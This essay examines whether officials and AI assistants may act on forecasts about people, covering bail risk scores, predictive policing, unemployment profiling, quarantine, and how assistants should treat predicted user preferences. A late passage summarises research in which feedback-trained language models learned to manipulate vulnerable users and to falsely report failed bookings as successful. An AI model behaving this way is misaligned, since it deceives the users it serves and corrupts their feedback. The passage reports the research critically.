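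When scores change decisions, the change may not last. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) examines a large Texas county that introduced a score overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but the effect disappeared within about two months. In Kentucky, Albright (2024) found that a lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions 50% more common in borderline cases. Judges seem to have valued the recommendation partly because they would get less of the blame if a release it supported went wrong.

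The most reliable evidence comes from two randomized trials of the Public Safety Assessment. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges saw the assessment for only some defendants between 2017 and 2019. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that it had almost no overall effect on their decisions. Ben-Michael (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that it didn't make judges' cash bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judges with the score, or with a large language model of the time, made the decisions less accurate.

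The score had a clearer effect in the second trial, in four Utah counties. Judges there make the first bail decision from paper files, with no hearing and no lawyers. In the 9,855 cases that Imai and colleagues analysed, judges released about 18% of defendants without cash bail when they didn't have the score and about 24% when they did. They were still much harsher than the score, demanding cash in about seven out of ten cases where they had seen a recommendation against it, whereas in Wisconsin the score was too harsh.

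Imai and colleagues find that whether the score improved decisions in Utah depends on how harmful one considers cash bail and crime to be. The more harm cash bail does, the stronger the case for showing judges the score. This is the same dispute over B and C, and a bigger trial wouldn't resolve it.

The judges may be to blame for these disappointing results. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* summarizes a study of an American city between 2016 and 2020, which found that a small fraction of judges did better than the algorithm when they could override it, while most did not. The better judges seem to have used details that the score left out, such as aggravating circumstances, whereas weaker ones jailed people for having an address in another state, which predicts little. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*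 (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) puts more of the blame on how courts introduced the scores.

These results do not refute the 2018 simulations, because Kleinberg and colleagues' model was more sophisticated than the Public Safety Assessment, which uses only nine facts about a defendant. But courts adopted scores partly in the hope of gains as large as those in the simulations, and they have not seen such gains. Kentucky's automatic release, which scored no one, reduced detention far more than the Texas score did, but it covered only low-level cases and more people missed court.

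### How accurate profiling can raise crime

The threshold formula assumes that other people won't change their behaviour when officials act on forecasts. Bernard Harcourt argues in *Against Prediction* (2007) that people might change their behaviour in response to policing, and that accurate profiling can therefore increase total crime. Whether it does depends on how strongly a group's offending responds to a change in policing (its elasticity).

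In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, police carry out 100 searches. At first they search everyone at the same rate. Then they notice that one group of 200 people offends twice as often as everyone else, and they move 20 of the searches to that group.

| | Profiled group | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Searches before profiling | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Offenders before profiling | 20 | 40 | 60 |
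| Searches after profiling | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Offenders after profiling | 18 | 44 | 62 |

Searches of the profiled group have doubled, but its members have few other ways to earn money, so their offending falls by only 10%. Everyone else faces a quarter fewer searches and responds more to the change, so their offending rises by 10%. There are now 62 offenders instead of 60. The police would probably think the policy was working, because their 100 searches now catch about seven offenders instead of six.

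The statistician Cosma Shalizi notes in a review of the book that this can happen without anyone planning or coordinating it. But the example works only if the groups differ greatly in elasticity. If doubling the searches had cut the profiled group's offending by more than 20%, total crime would have fallen. Peter Moskos, another reviewer, finds the argument intriguing but stronger in theory than in practice, because it relies on economic assumptions about how rationally people respond to policing.

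*Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2018) replies that statistical methods have no theoretical flaw if officials implement them properly. In the imaginary town, police would direct searches to where they deter the most crime, which may not be where the most offenders are. This is a good defence of prediction in general, but it gives up the simpler idea that police should concentrate on whoever has the highest risk. To direct searches this way, police would need to predict how each group will respond to them, and they rarely have the data. Harcourt's argument is much less of a problem for triage, because healthy people don't become ill in response to nurses paying more attention to the sick.

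### "Against Predictive Optimization"

Wang and colleagues object to the whole class of systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then make decisions about that person. They found 47 such systems in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and argue that the eight they examined closely share seven flaws.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, so extra teaching won't keep her |
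| The outcome in the data isn't what the institution cares about | A salesman closes many deals but drives customers away by being rude |
| The data come from different people | A lender knows about repayment only for people who got loans |
| Lives are hard to predict | Some crimes happen on the spur of the moment |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | A calibrated score can have a higher false positive rate for one racial group |
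| People can't effectively challenge the result | Defendants can't correct mistakes in the criminal history behind their COMPAS score |
| People adapt to the measure | A proposed score for allocating kidneys gave patients a reason to neglect their own |

"Against Predictive Optimization" concludes that people should presume a system illegitimate if it makes decisions about individuals by predicting their futures, until its developer shows otherwise. It offers 27 questions for developers to answer. Its evidence is uneven, because evidence it rates as "partial" can be research on a similar system or the paper's own analysis. For Velogica, a life-insurance tool, the evidence is partial for all seven of the paper's criticisms.

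One reply is that human judgment has most of these flaws too. A judge doesn't know whether bail will work, sees only the later conduct of people she released, and rarely explains her estimate in a way that a defendant could challenge. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* rejects this comparison, arguing that in hiring, lending and college admissions, software mostly replaces a bureaucracy rather than one person's hunch. Bureaucracies have rules, reasons and appeals because individuals are unreliable, and an institution may lose these protections when it switches to a model. This argument is convincing for a welfare office with a proper appeals process, but less convincing for a Utah judge with a paper file and nobody to argue the other side.

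A second dispute is about how often a decision-maker needs only a prediction. Some of the researchers behind the bail study had argued earlier that many policy problems resemble deciding whether to take an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't affect the weather, so a good forecast of rain is enough. Wang and colleagues say they haven't found any real policy problem like this. Bail isn't one, because detention and cash bail can change what a defendant does. But this is an argument for predicting the effects of each option, as Imai and colleagues propose, and a consequentialist has good reason to accept it.

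Wang and colleagues see little wrong with a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday and advertises to them. They expect more justification from governments, from anyone whose decision people can't escape by going elsewhere, and from systems that impose burdens instead of offering opportunities. The threshold formula gives a similar pattern, because a more serious burden has a larger C.

The remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof. A consequentialist can agree that developers should have to show that their system improves decisions, since nobody knows B until someone has tested the action. But he would require the same evidence for the judge's unaided guess and for the alternatives that Wang and colleagues suggest, such as fixed categories or a lottery among qualified applicants. If only the software has to be tested, a court can keep using a worse method indefinitely because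 nobody has measured it.

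## The case for allowing predictions that help and barring those that punish

The threshold formula lets an official offer help at a 10% risk but punish only above about 91%. Some writers would replace this sliding scale with a rule that, whatever the probability, an institution may use a forecast to give someone something they may want but not to burden them. A probation office could then offer a job placement to a man with a 95% risk of reoffending, but a court couldn't lengthen his sentence because of that score.

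People who take this position agree with the strict view about detention, but they support using forecasts to direct help. An agency with limited money has to find the people who need help most, and waiting until someone has spent a year out of work often means helping too late. It is hard to tell help from punishment, though, because agencies that burden people often say they are helping them, and a lot of real help comes with conditions.

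### Two uses for an unemployment forecast

Public employment services in several countries predict which newly unemployed people will still be out of work months later. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, distinguish "doves", who would give training first to the people at highest risk, from "hawks", who would withhold it from them as hopeless cases. Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, has a dovish system, while Austria designed a more hawkish one.

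IGAS's *Annex III Belgian Flanders* (2024), a study by the French government's social affairs inspectorate, describes how the Flemish employment service, VDAB, estimates each person's chance of finding a job within six months. VDAB's model combines labour market data with a person's work history, CV, job wishes and activity on the service's website, and sorts people into red, orange and green groups. Counsellors first call the people it rates least likely to find work, and call everyone else within six weeks. They send people who need more help to one of about 60 centres that offer counselling and training.

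VDAB still uses such a model. Its monthly report on job seekers, *Werkzoekendenbericht augustus 2026* (2026), describes an AI model that updates the six-month estimate every day. The service combines this estimate with counsellors' own assessments. The forecast may matter less in practice than the design suggests. *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) found that the algorithm assigned only a small fraction of the job seekers studied to counselling, and that counsellors seemed to have useful information of their own.

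Austria's employment service, the AMS, announced its system in October 2018. It planned to divide job seekers into three groups, which Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, describe as follows:

| Group | Predicted chance of work | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A | Above 66% for at least three months' work within the next seven months | Less, because they would probably find a job anyway |
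| B | Everyone else | Most of the spending on training and similar programmes |
| C | Below 25% for at least six months' work within the next two years | Less, with supervision by an outside organisation |

The AMS argued that expensive programmes did little for people in groups A and C. Critics objected most to how the model scored women. In the version the AMS published, being a woman lowered a person's score, and having to care for relatives lowered it further, but only for women. The head of the AMS said this reflected the "harsh reality" of the labour market.

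Supporters of the purpose-based view can point out that a lower predicted chance of work moves a woman up the queue for a call in Flanders, whereas in Austria the same prediction could have put her in group C and kept her from getting a training place. Zezulka and Genin found a similar effect when they simulated the Flemish policy. Their model gave women higher risk scores, so women got more of the useful training places. The gap in long-term unemployment between women and men was 3.2 percentage points, compared with 4.1 when the researchers adjusted the scores to be more alike for both sexes.

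The same simulation tested the hawks' claim that their approach is more efficient. It used records of 32,148 people who were unemployed in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003. Zezulka and Genin estimated how well each programme would work for each person, then filled the available places in two ways, starting either with the people at highest risk (the Flemish policy) or with those in the middle of the range (the Austrian policy). If caseworkers always picked the best available programme for each person, 38.6% of people became long-term unemployed under both policies, and the gender gap was only 0.2 points smaller under the Flemish one. Matching people to programmes mattered more, cutting long-term unemployment by about 1.5 points compared with random assignment. These are simulated results from old data, so they don't prove that the doves are right, but they remove the main reason for accepting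 the Austrian design.

Austria's system also misclassified more than 30% of job seekers when Eva Achterhold and other researchers tested the model. It tended to put women in the high-chance group by mistake, which would have denied them support because their chances were overrated, not underrated as critics had feared.

The AMS never introduced the system nationwide. Advisers would have had to use it from January 2021, but Austria's data protection authority banned it in August 2020, partly because it saw no sufficient legal basis. After five years of litigation, the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS on 1 September 2025. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court reasoned that advisers kept full authority over decisions and could override the model. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*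 reports that the AMS had by then deleted all the data and that its head said it wouldn't revive the project. The case was largely about whether advisers or the model made the decisions, so it didn't settle whether an employment service should give less help to people with the worst prospects.

The Austrian plan poses a problem for anyone who wants to allow help and bar punishment. The AMS could have called the whole system supportive, since it meant to fine nobody and to send training where it would do the most good. Any service with too few places, including the Flemish one, also makes somebody wait. Supporters therefore need a baseline for deciding when less help amounts to a burden. A reasonable one is what the person would have received without a forecast. By that standard, a few weeks' wait for a phone call is a small burden, but a man in group C who would otherwise have had a fair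 chance of a training course has lost something substantial.

### Answering risk with support

The same argument has been going on in criminal justice, where a high score usually has worse consequences than a missed course. Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues argue in *Interventions over Predictions* (2017) that the debate about whether risk scores are accurate and unbiased has distracted people from asking what the scores are for. The American tools of the 1970s relied on facts such as age and criminal record. A judge could use them to decide whom not to release, but not to learn how to make anyone less likely to offend, because people can't change their age or their past.

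Later tools added "needs" that officials could do something about, such as unemployment and drug use. Barabas and colleagues support this aim but object to the statistics, because the tools still pick out whatever correlates with rearrest. In their example, heavy policing of an area causes both more rearrests and more resentment of the police, so resentment predicts rearrest very well. But a course that made people less resentful wouldn't reduce rearrests, because the police would still stop them just as often. Barabas and colleagues would rather use machine learning to suggest possible causes of crime, and then run experiments to find out which interventions work. A consequentialist who wants officials to predict the effects of their actions could agree with most of this.

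In *Bias In, Bias Out*, the legal scholar Sandra Mayson (2018) argues that any method of prediction, including a judge's intuition, carries the racial inequalities of the past into the future. Since getting rid of algorithms wouldn't solve this problem, she would keep risk scores but change how officials respond to them. She argues that if officials can't measure a risk without racial distortion, the measurement can't justify coercing anyone. If they can measure it reliably, they should respond with support instead of restraint whenever possible.

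Responding to predicted risk with support "whenever possible", as Mayson proposes, makes errors much less harmful. If police arrest members of one group too often, a model trained on arrests will overestimate their risk. Members of that group would then get more help than they need, instead of spending too long in jail as they do under the usual system. Mayson doesn't propose an absolute ban on restraint, since "whenever possible" allows it when support isn't enough. Anyone who does want an absolute ban has to say what should happen when a dangerous man refuses every offer of help, and explain why isolating people with infections is acceptable.

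### Desert and disease

According to an influential account by Stephen Morse, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, a state may confine people because they deserve punishment for a crime, or because a disease makes them dangerous and they aren't responsible for the danger. In *Neither Desert nor Disease*, Morse (1999) considers people who fit neither description. They are dangerous and responsible for what they do, but haven't committed an offence for which they still deserve to be locked up. In *Protecting Liberty and Autonomy*, he argues that the state should leave such people free, and accepts that this will make the public somewhat less safe.

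This reasoning is close to Walen's contrast between a disease carrier and a man who can decide not to commit an assault, but it also covers mental illness. The threat of punishment may not deter a man in a psychotic episode who believes his neighbours are poisoning him, since he can't weigh the reasons for leaving them alone.

Morse especially criticizes American laws that let states keep some sexual offenders in custody after their prison sentences end, on the ground that a mental abnormality makes them likely to reoffend. The Supreme Court accepted this as civil commitment, the power to confine people because of mental illness. Morse calls it punishment by other means. After convicting a man on the basis that he could have controlled himself, the state holds him on the basis that he can't. A state could reply that self-control comes in degrees, but then it should have considered his poor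 self-control when sentencing him.

Quarantine is a harder test of this distinction. In *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas compares it with detaining offenders who have already served whatever punishment they deserved. Both take away much of a person's freedom of movement, though the person doesn't deserve to lose it and is usually capable of making their own decisions. Yet far fewer people object to quarantine.

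Morse's distinction seems to explain why, because the danger from a carrier comes from her infection. But a carrier mostly infects others by meeting them, which she can choose not to do. Officials need to lock her in only if she wouldn't stay at home when asked, and then they are confining her partly because of a choice they expect her to make. That is also why a state detains a man who might commit an assault.

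Mary Mallon's case shows how prevention and punishment can merge. Mallon was a New York cook who carried typhoid without symptoms. The city isolated her in 1907 and released her in 1910, after she promised to stop cooking for other people. In 1915 officials found her working in the kitchen of a maternity hospital where typhoid had broken out, and they confined her until she died in 1938. Her infection was as dangerous in 1910 as in 1915, but by 1915 she had broken her promise, and officials expected her to do it again.

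Quarantine covers people who have been near an infected person but may be healthy. Officials observe that these people were exposed, infer that they may now be infected, and predict that they may infect others. Most people probably tolerate this for reasons that have little to do with disease itself. Quarantine usually lasts days or weeks, applies to anyone who was exposed, and implies no judgment of anyone's character. It can also end with a negative test, whereas no test can show that someone in preventive detention won't attack anyone.

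So Morse's distinction is principled where an illness stops someone from responding to reasons, but it explains only part of why quarantine is acceptable. Supporters of the purpose-based view could still allow a few burdens that rest on a forecast, provided they are short, carry no blame and end as soon as someone can show that the danger has passed. Preventive detention would rarely qualify, though Morse (2004), in *Preventive Confinement of Dangerous Offenders*, finds that it is more common in the United States than people assume and predicts that it will continue.

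### When help turns into pressure

In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office kept a list of people it expected to commit crimes. The *Tampa Bay Times*, which exposed the programme in 2020, reported that the office chose them using arrest histories, other intelligence and its analysts' judgment. The office also classed schoolchildren as "at risk". Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff's Office Agrees To End 'Predictive Policing' Program That Targeted Students* notes that one D in a semester or three or four absences in a quarter was enough for that label, and that being the victim of a personal crime also counted as a risk factor.

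A school might use the same facts to decide which children need a tutor or a counsellor. The sheriff's office sometimes spoke of support too, and in 2021 it sent people on its main list letters promising more support along with more accountability. But people on the list mostly got visits from deputies. The Institute for Justice (2021), the law firm that sued the county, described deputies turning up unannounced, demanding to come in, and ticketing families who didn't cooperate for overgrown grass or missing house numbers. A former deputy said they had orders to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue". According to the Institute for Justice (2025), another deputy boasted in a performance review of giving one mother so many citations that she lost her home.

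Robert Jones, whose son was on the list, said deputies came to his home hundreds of times in a year. FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program* reports that they arrested his son 16 times and Jones himself six times. A forecast that someone will be arrested is likely to come true if deputies keep visiting him and looking for reasons to arrest him.

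The lawsuit ended in December 2024, just before trial. Mitch Perry reported that the sheriff's office admitted violating the US Constitution and agreed to pay four residents $105,000 and never to run a similar programme. The office had told the court in 2023 that it was phasing out the list. But it told Reason that it would "never apologize for keeping our community safe" (*Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit*, 2024).

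Pasco is an easy case, because the deputies' conduct would have been wrong whatever list they used. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is a harder case. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced it in 2016 for staff who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect. The tool draws on county records, including jail, welfare benefits and mental health treatment records, and gives the family a score from 1 to 20. Staff then decide whether to send an investigator. The county has a duty to protect children, and it can reasonably describe an investigation as a way to find out what a family needs. But parents know that an investigator can start a process that ends with the county taking their child. They can't safely refuse the visit, and the agency may hold it against them if they turn down services it recommends.

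Virginia Eubanks criticised the tool in *Automating Inequality* (2018) for relying on records of families who use public services. A mother who gets treatment for addiction at a public clinic leaves a record that the county can use to score her, while a richer mother who pays a private clinic doesn't. Asking for help may therefore make the first mother look riskier. If parents come to believe this, some will avoid the clinic, which is bad for them and their children.

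Another county programme, Hello Baby, avoids much of this problem. Since 2020, it has used a predictive model to decide which parents of newborns to offer the most intensive support. Parents can opt out of the scoring or decline the support, and the county says it doesn't use these scores in child abuse investigations. Both programmes use much the same kind of data, so they differ mainly in what the county can do to a family afterwards.

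### What would make the help real

These cases suggest that the use of a prediction counts as supportive if it meets three conditions. The person must be able to refuse what the institution offers, refusing must not disadvantage them, and nobody may reuse the data or the score for enforcement.

VDAB, the Flemish employment service, doesn't fully meet the second condition, although it looks like a good example of a supportive system. According to IGAS, job seekers on benefits who miss an appointment or refuse training can get a warning and then lose benefits for between four and 52 weeks. VDAB imposed 17,251 sanctions in 2021, which IGAS puts at 13.9% of job seekers. The rules apply to everyone on benefits, whatever their score, but VDAB first calls in the people whom the model places furthest from work, so they have more chances to miss an appointment. Losing benefits may also be more serious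 now that Belgium limits unemployment benefits to two years. The figure in Belga's *Nearly 44,000 Flemish job seekers risk losing benefits* (2026) covers only those who could reach that limit in the first half of 2026.

An employment service can reasonably require some things of the people it pays. A fairer reading of the second condition uses the same baseline as before, so that refusing an offer leaves a person no worse off than if nobody had made a forecast. VDAB could keep the interviews that every claimant must attend, but stop sanctioning people for turning down extra appointments offered because of their score.

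Keeping the data away from enforcement is probably the hardest condition to meet. Barabas and colleagues mention American judges who cited a defendant's needs score at sentencing, although the score was meant to help plan probation. In Pasco, the sheriff ended up with information about children's schooling, and the British homicide prediction project listed health data on self-harm and addiction as likely to be useful. *Deep learning and AI for better skills matching*, Klewais's slides about VDAB's own model, lists a person's chances of finding work alongside "activity monitoring of a jobseeker". This doesn't show that VDAB uses the score to decide sanctions, but the agency that makes the forecast can also recommend stopping someone's benefits. A law against using forecasts for enforcement is stronger protection than a promise, and deleting the score once the offer has been made is stronger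 still, because a later government could change the law.

The three conditions work best when the person at risk is the one who can refuse. In Hello Baby, the parents decide whether to accept help, but the baby bears the risk. If parents with the highest score decline every visit, the county must wait until somebody reports a concern, and the child may be harmed before then. A consequentialist would say that a high enough probability justifies sending someone anyway. Supporters of voluntary help can answer that frightened families hide from agencies that force their way in, so coercion may protect fewer children overall. That claim about families could be false, and if it is, anyone who still wants to bar forced visits has to accept that some children will suffer harm the county could have prevented.

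## The case for telling people a forecast but leaving the decision to them

Voluntary help works best when the person at risk is the one who can refuse it, which is usually true of people who use AI assistants. If a woman asks a chatbot to send an angry email or find her a hotel, she will bear most of the consequences. The assistant can also ask her what she wants, whereas a judge can't learn whether a defendant will reoffend by asking him. On the fourth view, an assistant may therefore forecast what a user will choose or regret and tell her the forecast, but she should make the decision.

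This view applies even when the forecast is accurate and the assistant acts only to help the user. If it books the hotel she would have picked, she can still complain that the choice was hers and nobody asked her.

### OpenAI's rule on predicted decisions

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, a document describing how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI released a new version on 29 October 2026 because, as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. To use that judgment, models have to guess what people want.

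In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI describes how a model can guess too little or too much about what its user wants. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases its user didn't foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own, which risks paternalism, or overriding people for their own good.

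OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences, or more time to think. Its example is a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help her think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

Suppose a user dictates a furious resignation letter at midnight, and the model predicts an 80% chance that she will regret sending it. It can tell her so and suggest rereading the letter in the morning. If she still wants to send it, the decision is hers. The model would break the rule of leaving the decision to her if it quietly softened her wording or pretended to have sent the letter, even if the chance of regret were 99%.

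Assistants now have much more to base such guesses on, because many of them remember earlier conversations. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new Spec's subsection "consider context carefully" explains how memories and past conversations should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model shouldn't generalise too far from what it remembers, override the details of a request, or give away private information. If a user has picked the cheapest flight three times, her assistant can reasonably put cheap flights first, but not when she has just asked for a direct one. In an example from Loupia's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026), a user who has mentioned her pregnancy in another chat asks ChatGPT to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants,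 and ChatGPT should leave the pregnancy out.

The Spec describes how the models should behave, which may differ from how they actually behave. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) and *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) both note OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The email is a fairly easy case, since the model can ask a question and waiting for the answer does no harm.

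### Claude's constitution

Anthropic introduced a constitution for its assistant Claude in *Claude's new constitution* on 22 January 2026. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to respect a user's "right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview". If someone wants to do something legal but very dangerous, Claude can express concern but should accept that the decision is theirs. Similarly, if a programmer asks Claude to fix one bug, Claude should point out any others it notices, because she probably wants the whole program to work, but it shouldn't necessarily fix them.

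Askell and Carlsmith also ask Claude to give weight to a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as her immediate interests. To keep this from becoming paternalistic, they warn Claude against making "too many of its own assumptions about what the user 'really' wants" and tell it to ask for clarification when a request is truly ambiguous. Anthropic similarly warns Claude against guessing a user's age from inconclusive clues.

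The two companies agree on most cases, but Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explained that the company prefers models that follow a chain of command because it would be settling moral questions for everyone if it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society. Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, including when a user depends on Claude. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection", as most people would if they asked for a piece of code and didn't want to learn programming. But if someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support. This is a gentle intervention that she can ignore, but she may never have asked for it,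 and it rests on an inference about what is good for her.

Askell and Carlsmith also point out that a patient may want to talk through a difficult diagnosis without hearing how likely the treatment is to work. They suggest that Claude gently find out what the patient wants to know. Someone who believes that people should make their own decisions ought to agree, since whether to hear a forecast is one of those decisions. Offering that choice is awkward, though, because asking "do you want to know your chances?" can suggest that they are bad.

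### Why a predicted yes is not consent

In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), the philosopher Berislav Marušić argues that people should not treat their own future choices only as things to predict. Suppose a smoker is deciding whether to quit and knows that most attempts fail. If she treats the question as a forecast, she should conclude that she will probably still be smoking next year. Marušić argues that she should instead ask whether she has good reason to quit, and then decide, because whether she smokes is up to her. She can still use the statistics to judge how hard quitting will be and what precautions to take.

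One objection is that this allows wishful thinking. The people who failed had also decided to quit, many of them sincerely, so her decision doesn't obviously set her apart from them. Marušić's argument is about what she should believe about herself. Her assistant doesn't decide whether she quits, so it has only the evidence to go on and may be right to expect a relapse.

Even so, the assistant's forecast doesn't tell her what to do. If the assistant keeps cigarettes on her weekly shopping order because it expects her to relapse, it treats her decision as made while she is still deciding, and makes quitting harder.

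Consent raises a related problem. It permits someone to do what would otherwise wrong the person consenting, such as operating on her or spending her money. In his 1973 essay *The Original Position*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a man who doesn't know on Monday that his painting is valuable, and who would have sold it for $100 that day if anyone had offered. On Tuesday he learns its value. Nobody could fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday.

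A forecast that someone will agree tomorrow is stronger than Dworkin's case, because she may really be about to say yes. But until she does, she is free to say no, and even an assistant that knew her answer for certain would not have her permission today. Between close friends, asking is often a formality, and a man who borrows his neighbour's ladder, knowing that she always lends it, does her very little wrong. So a confident and correct forecast can make acting without consent less serious, and it may be the best guide available when someone is unconscious. An assistant doesn't have that excuse when its user can answer a message within a minute.

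### What people would want if they knew more

The main rival to this view is that a person's good depends on what she would want if she were better informed. The philosopher Peter Railton gave an influential version in two 1986 papers, *Moral Realism* and *Facts and Values*. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk to settle his stomach. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagines "Lonnie-Plus", who has full knowledge of Lonnie's condition and reasons without mistakes. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him.

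If Railton is right, an assistant that only follows requests can let people down. Lonnie wants milk because he thinks it will make him feel better, but bringing it to him defeats that purpose. Someone might conclude that the assistant should work out what Lonnie-Plus would want and arrange that. The angry email seems to fit the same pattern, where what counts is what the user would want if they were calmer and better informed.

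Some philosophers doubt that this idealised adviser makes sense. Connie Rosati argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that learning everything about every life a person could lead might change her so much that she would have no special authority over the original person. A woman deciding whether to have children can't simply defer to a version of herself who has vividly experienced both lives, because that version may care about different things. This objection matters less for Lonnie, who is missing only one fact.

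A simpler answer is to tell Lonnie that he is dehydrated. He would probably then ask for water himself. Railton's theory concerns what is good for Lonnie, and someone can accept all of it without thinking that anyone else may decide what he drinks. Telling him also tests the assistant's guess, since he may correct it, for example by saying that he has already drunk two litres of water.

Explaining a forecast doesn't always work, because someone can know she will regret an email and send it anyway. A defender of ideal preferences can object that leaving the decision to her then means watching her do something she herself will call a mistake. People who want her to decide have to accept this drawback, but they can reduce it by letting her make rules in advance. If she tells her assistant on a calm afternoon to hold any email she writes after midnight, it is following her instruction when it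 holds one. But if she tells it at one in the morning to ignore the rule, it will still be hard to decide which instruction it should follow.

### When the assistant changes the preference

An assistant that talks to someone every day can change what she wants, though both sides have so far assumed that her preferences are already there for it to discover. In the usual mathematical model, a person's preferences are a fixed function that scores outcomes, and the AI system tries to get a high score. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues let that function change over time, partly in response to what the system does. Judging whether the system did well then requires choosing which version of the person's preferences to score it by.

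Suppose a woman likes writing her own emails, and an assistant can either comment on her drafts or write everything for her. At first, she would rate a month of comments at 6 and a month of ghostwriting at 1. After a month of ghostwriting, she is out of practice and relies on it, so she rates it at 9. Getting comments doesn't change her preferences. The totals over a year are as follows.

| Preferences used for scoring | Comments on her drafts | Ghostwriting |
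|---|---|---|
| Those she has each month | 12 × 6 = 72 | 1 + 11 × 9 = 100 |
| Those she started with | 12 × 6 = 72 | 12 × 1 = 12 |
| Those she ends the year with | 12 × 6 = 72 | 12 × 9 = 108 |

A company that trained the assistant on monthly satisfaction would reward it for ghostwriting, although she would have objected at the start. Always scoring the assistant by a person's original preferences doesn't work well either, because people often want to change. Someone who takes up opera may be bored for the first few months and later be glad they started. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of serving a person whose preferences can change, and found that each one either allowed unwanted influence or made the system too cautious to be much use.

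In later experiments, language models learned to exploit this. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on positive feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and treated the rest normally. In one test, a booking assistant learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, because they gave their ratings before finding out. Because the users were simulated and the researchers designed the tests to reward manipulation, the results don't show how often commercial assistants do this.

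In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues searched about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could lead people to distorted beliefs, or to value judgments and actions that weren't really their own. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for such harm, so a company can't rely on ratings to detect it.

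This weakens the argument that an assistant may act first if the user will be glad afterwards. She may be glad partly because of what the assistant did. It is also a problem for the view that assistants should only inform, because telling a user that she will probably regret something can change her mind, and so can the choice of when to tell her. By Askell and Carlsmith's test, Claude is probably manipulating someone if it is influencing her in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that it expects would upset her if she found out. "I'm mentioning this because you regretted a similar email in March" passes easily. The test works less well for slow changes such as the one in the table, because a person can get out of practice without anyone hiding anything.

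### A non-refundable booking

Suppose Maya asks an AI agent, an assistant that can take actions such as making payments, to look into hotels for a conference. It finds a non-refundable room for $400 and estimates from her past trips that there is a 90% chance she would approve. It has her card details and could book the room now or ask her first.

Let p be the chance that she would approve, L what she loses if the agent makes a booking that she would have refused, and k the cost of asking, including any cost of waiting for her answer. If she would have approved, she gets the room either way. Booking without asking therefore saves k but risks L, and it is better on average only when

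(1 − p) × L < k

which rearranges to

p > 1 − k / L

If Maya has her phone in her hand, asking her might take a minute of her time, worth perhaps $1. Booking without asking would save that dollar but lose her 0.1 × $400 = $40 on average. The probability needed to justify booking without asking therefore depends on the circumstances.

| Situation | L | k | Approval probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
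| Non-refundable room, Maya can answer now | $400 | $1 | 99.75% |
| Non-refundable museum ticket, Maya can answer now | $20 | $1 | 95% |
| Room she can cancel free of charge with a little effort | $2 | $1 | 50% |
| Non-refundable room, Maya is on a long flight and rooms are selling out | $400 | $100 | 75% |

In the first case, a consequentialist and someone who insists on consent would both say the agent should ask Maya. The agent could hardly ever be sure enough of her answer to skip the question. Even if she had accepted all of its last 30 suggestions, she could easily be someone who refuses one in 20. In the third case, the agent's choice matters little because Maya can undo it, but the agent should tell her it has made the booking.

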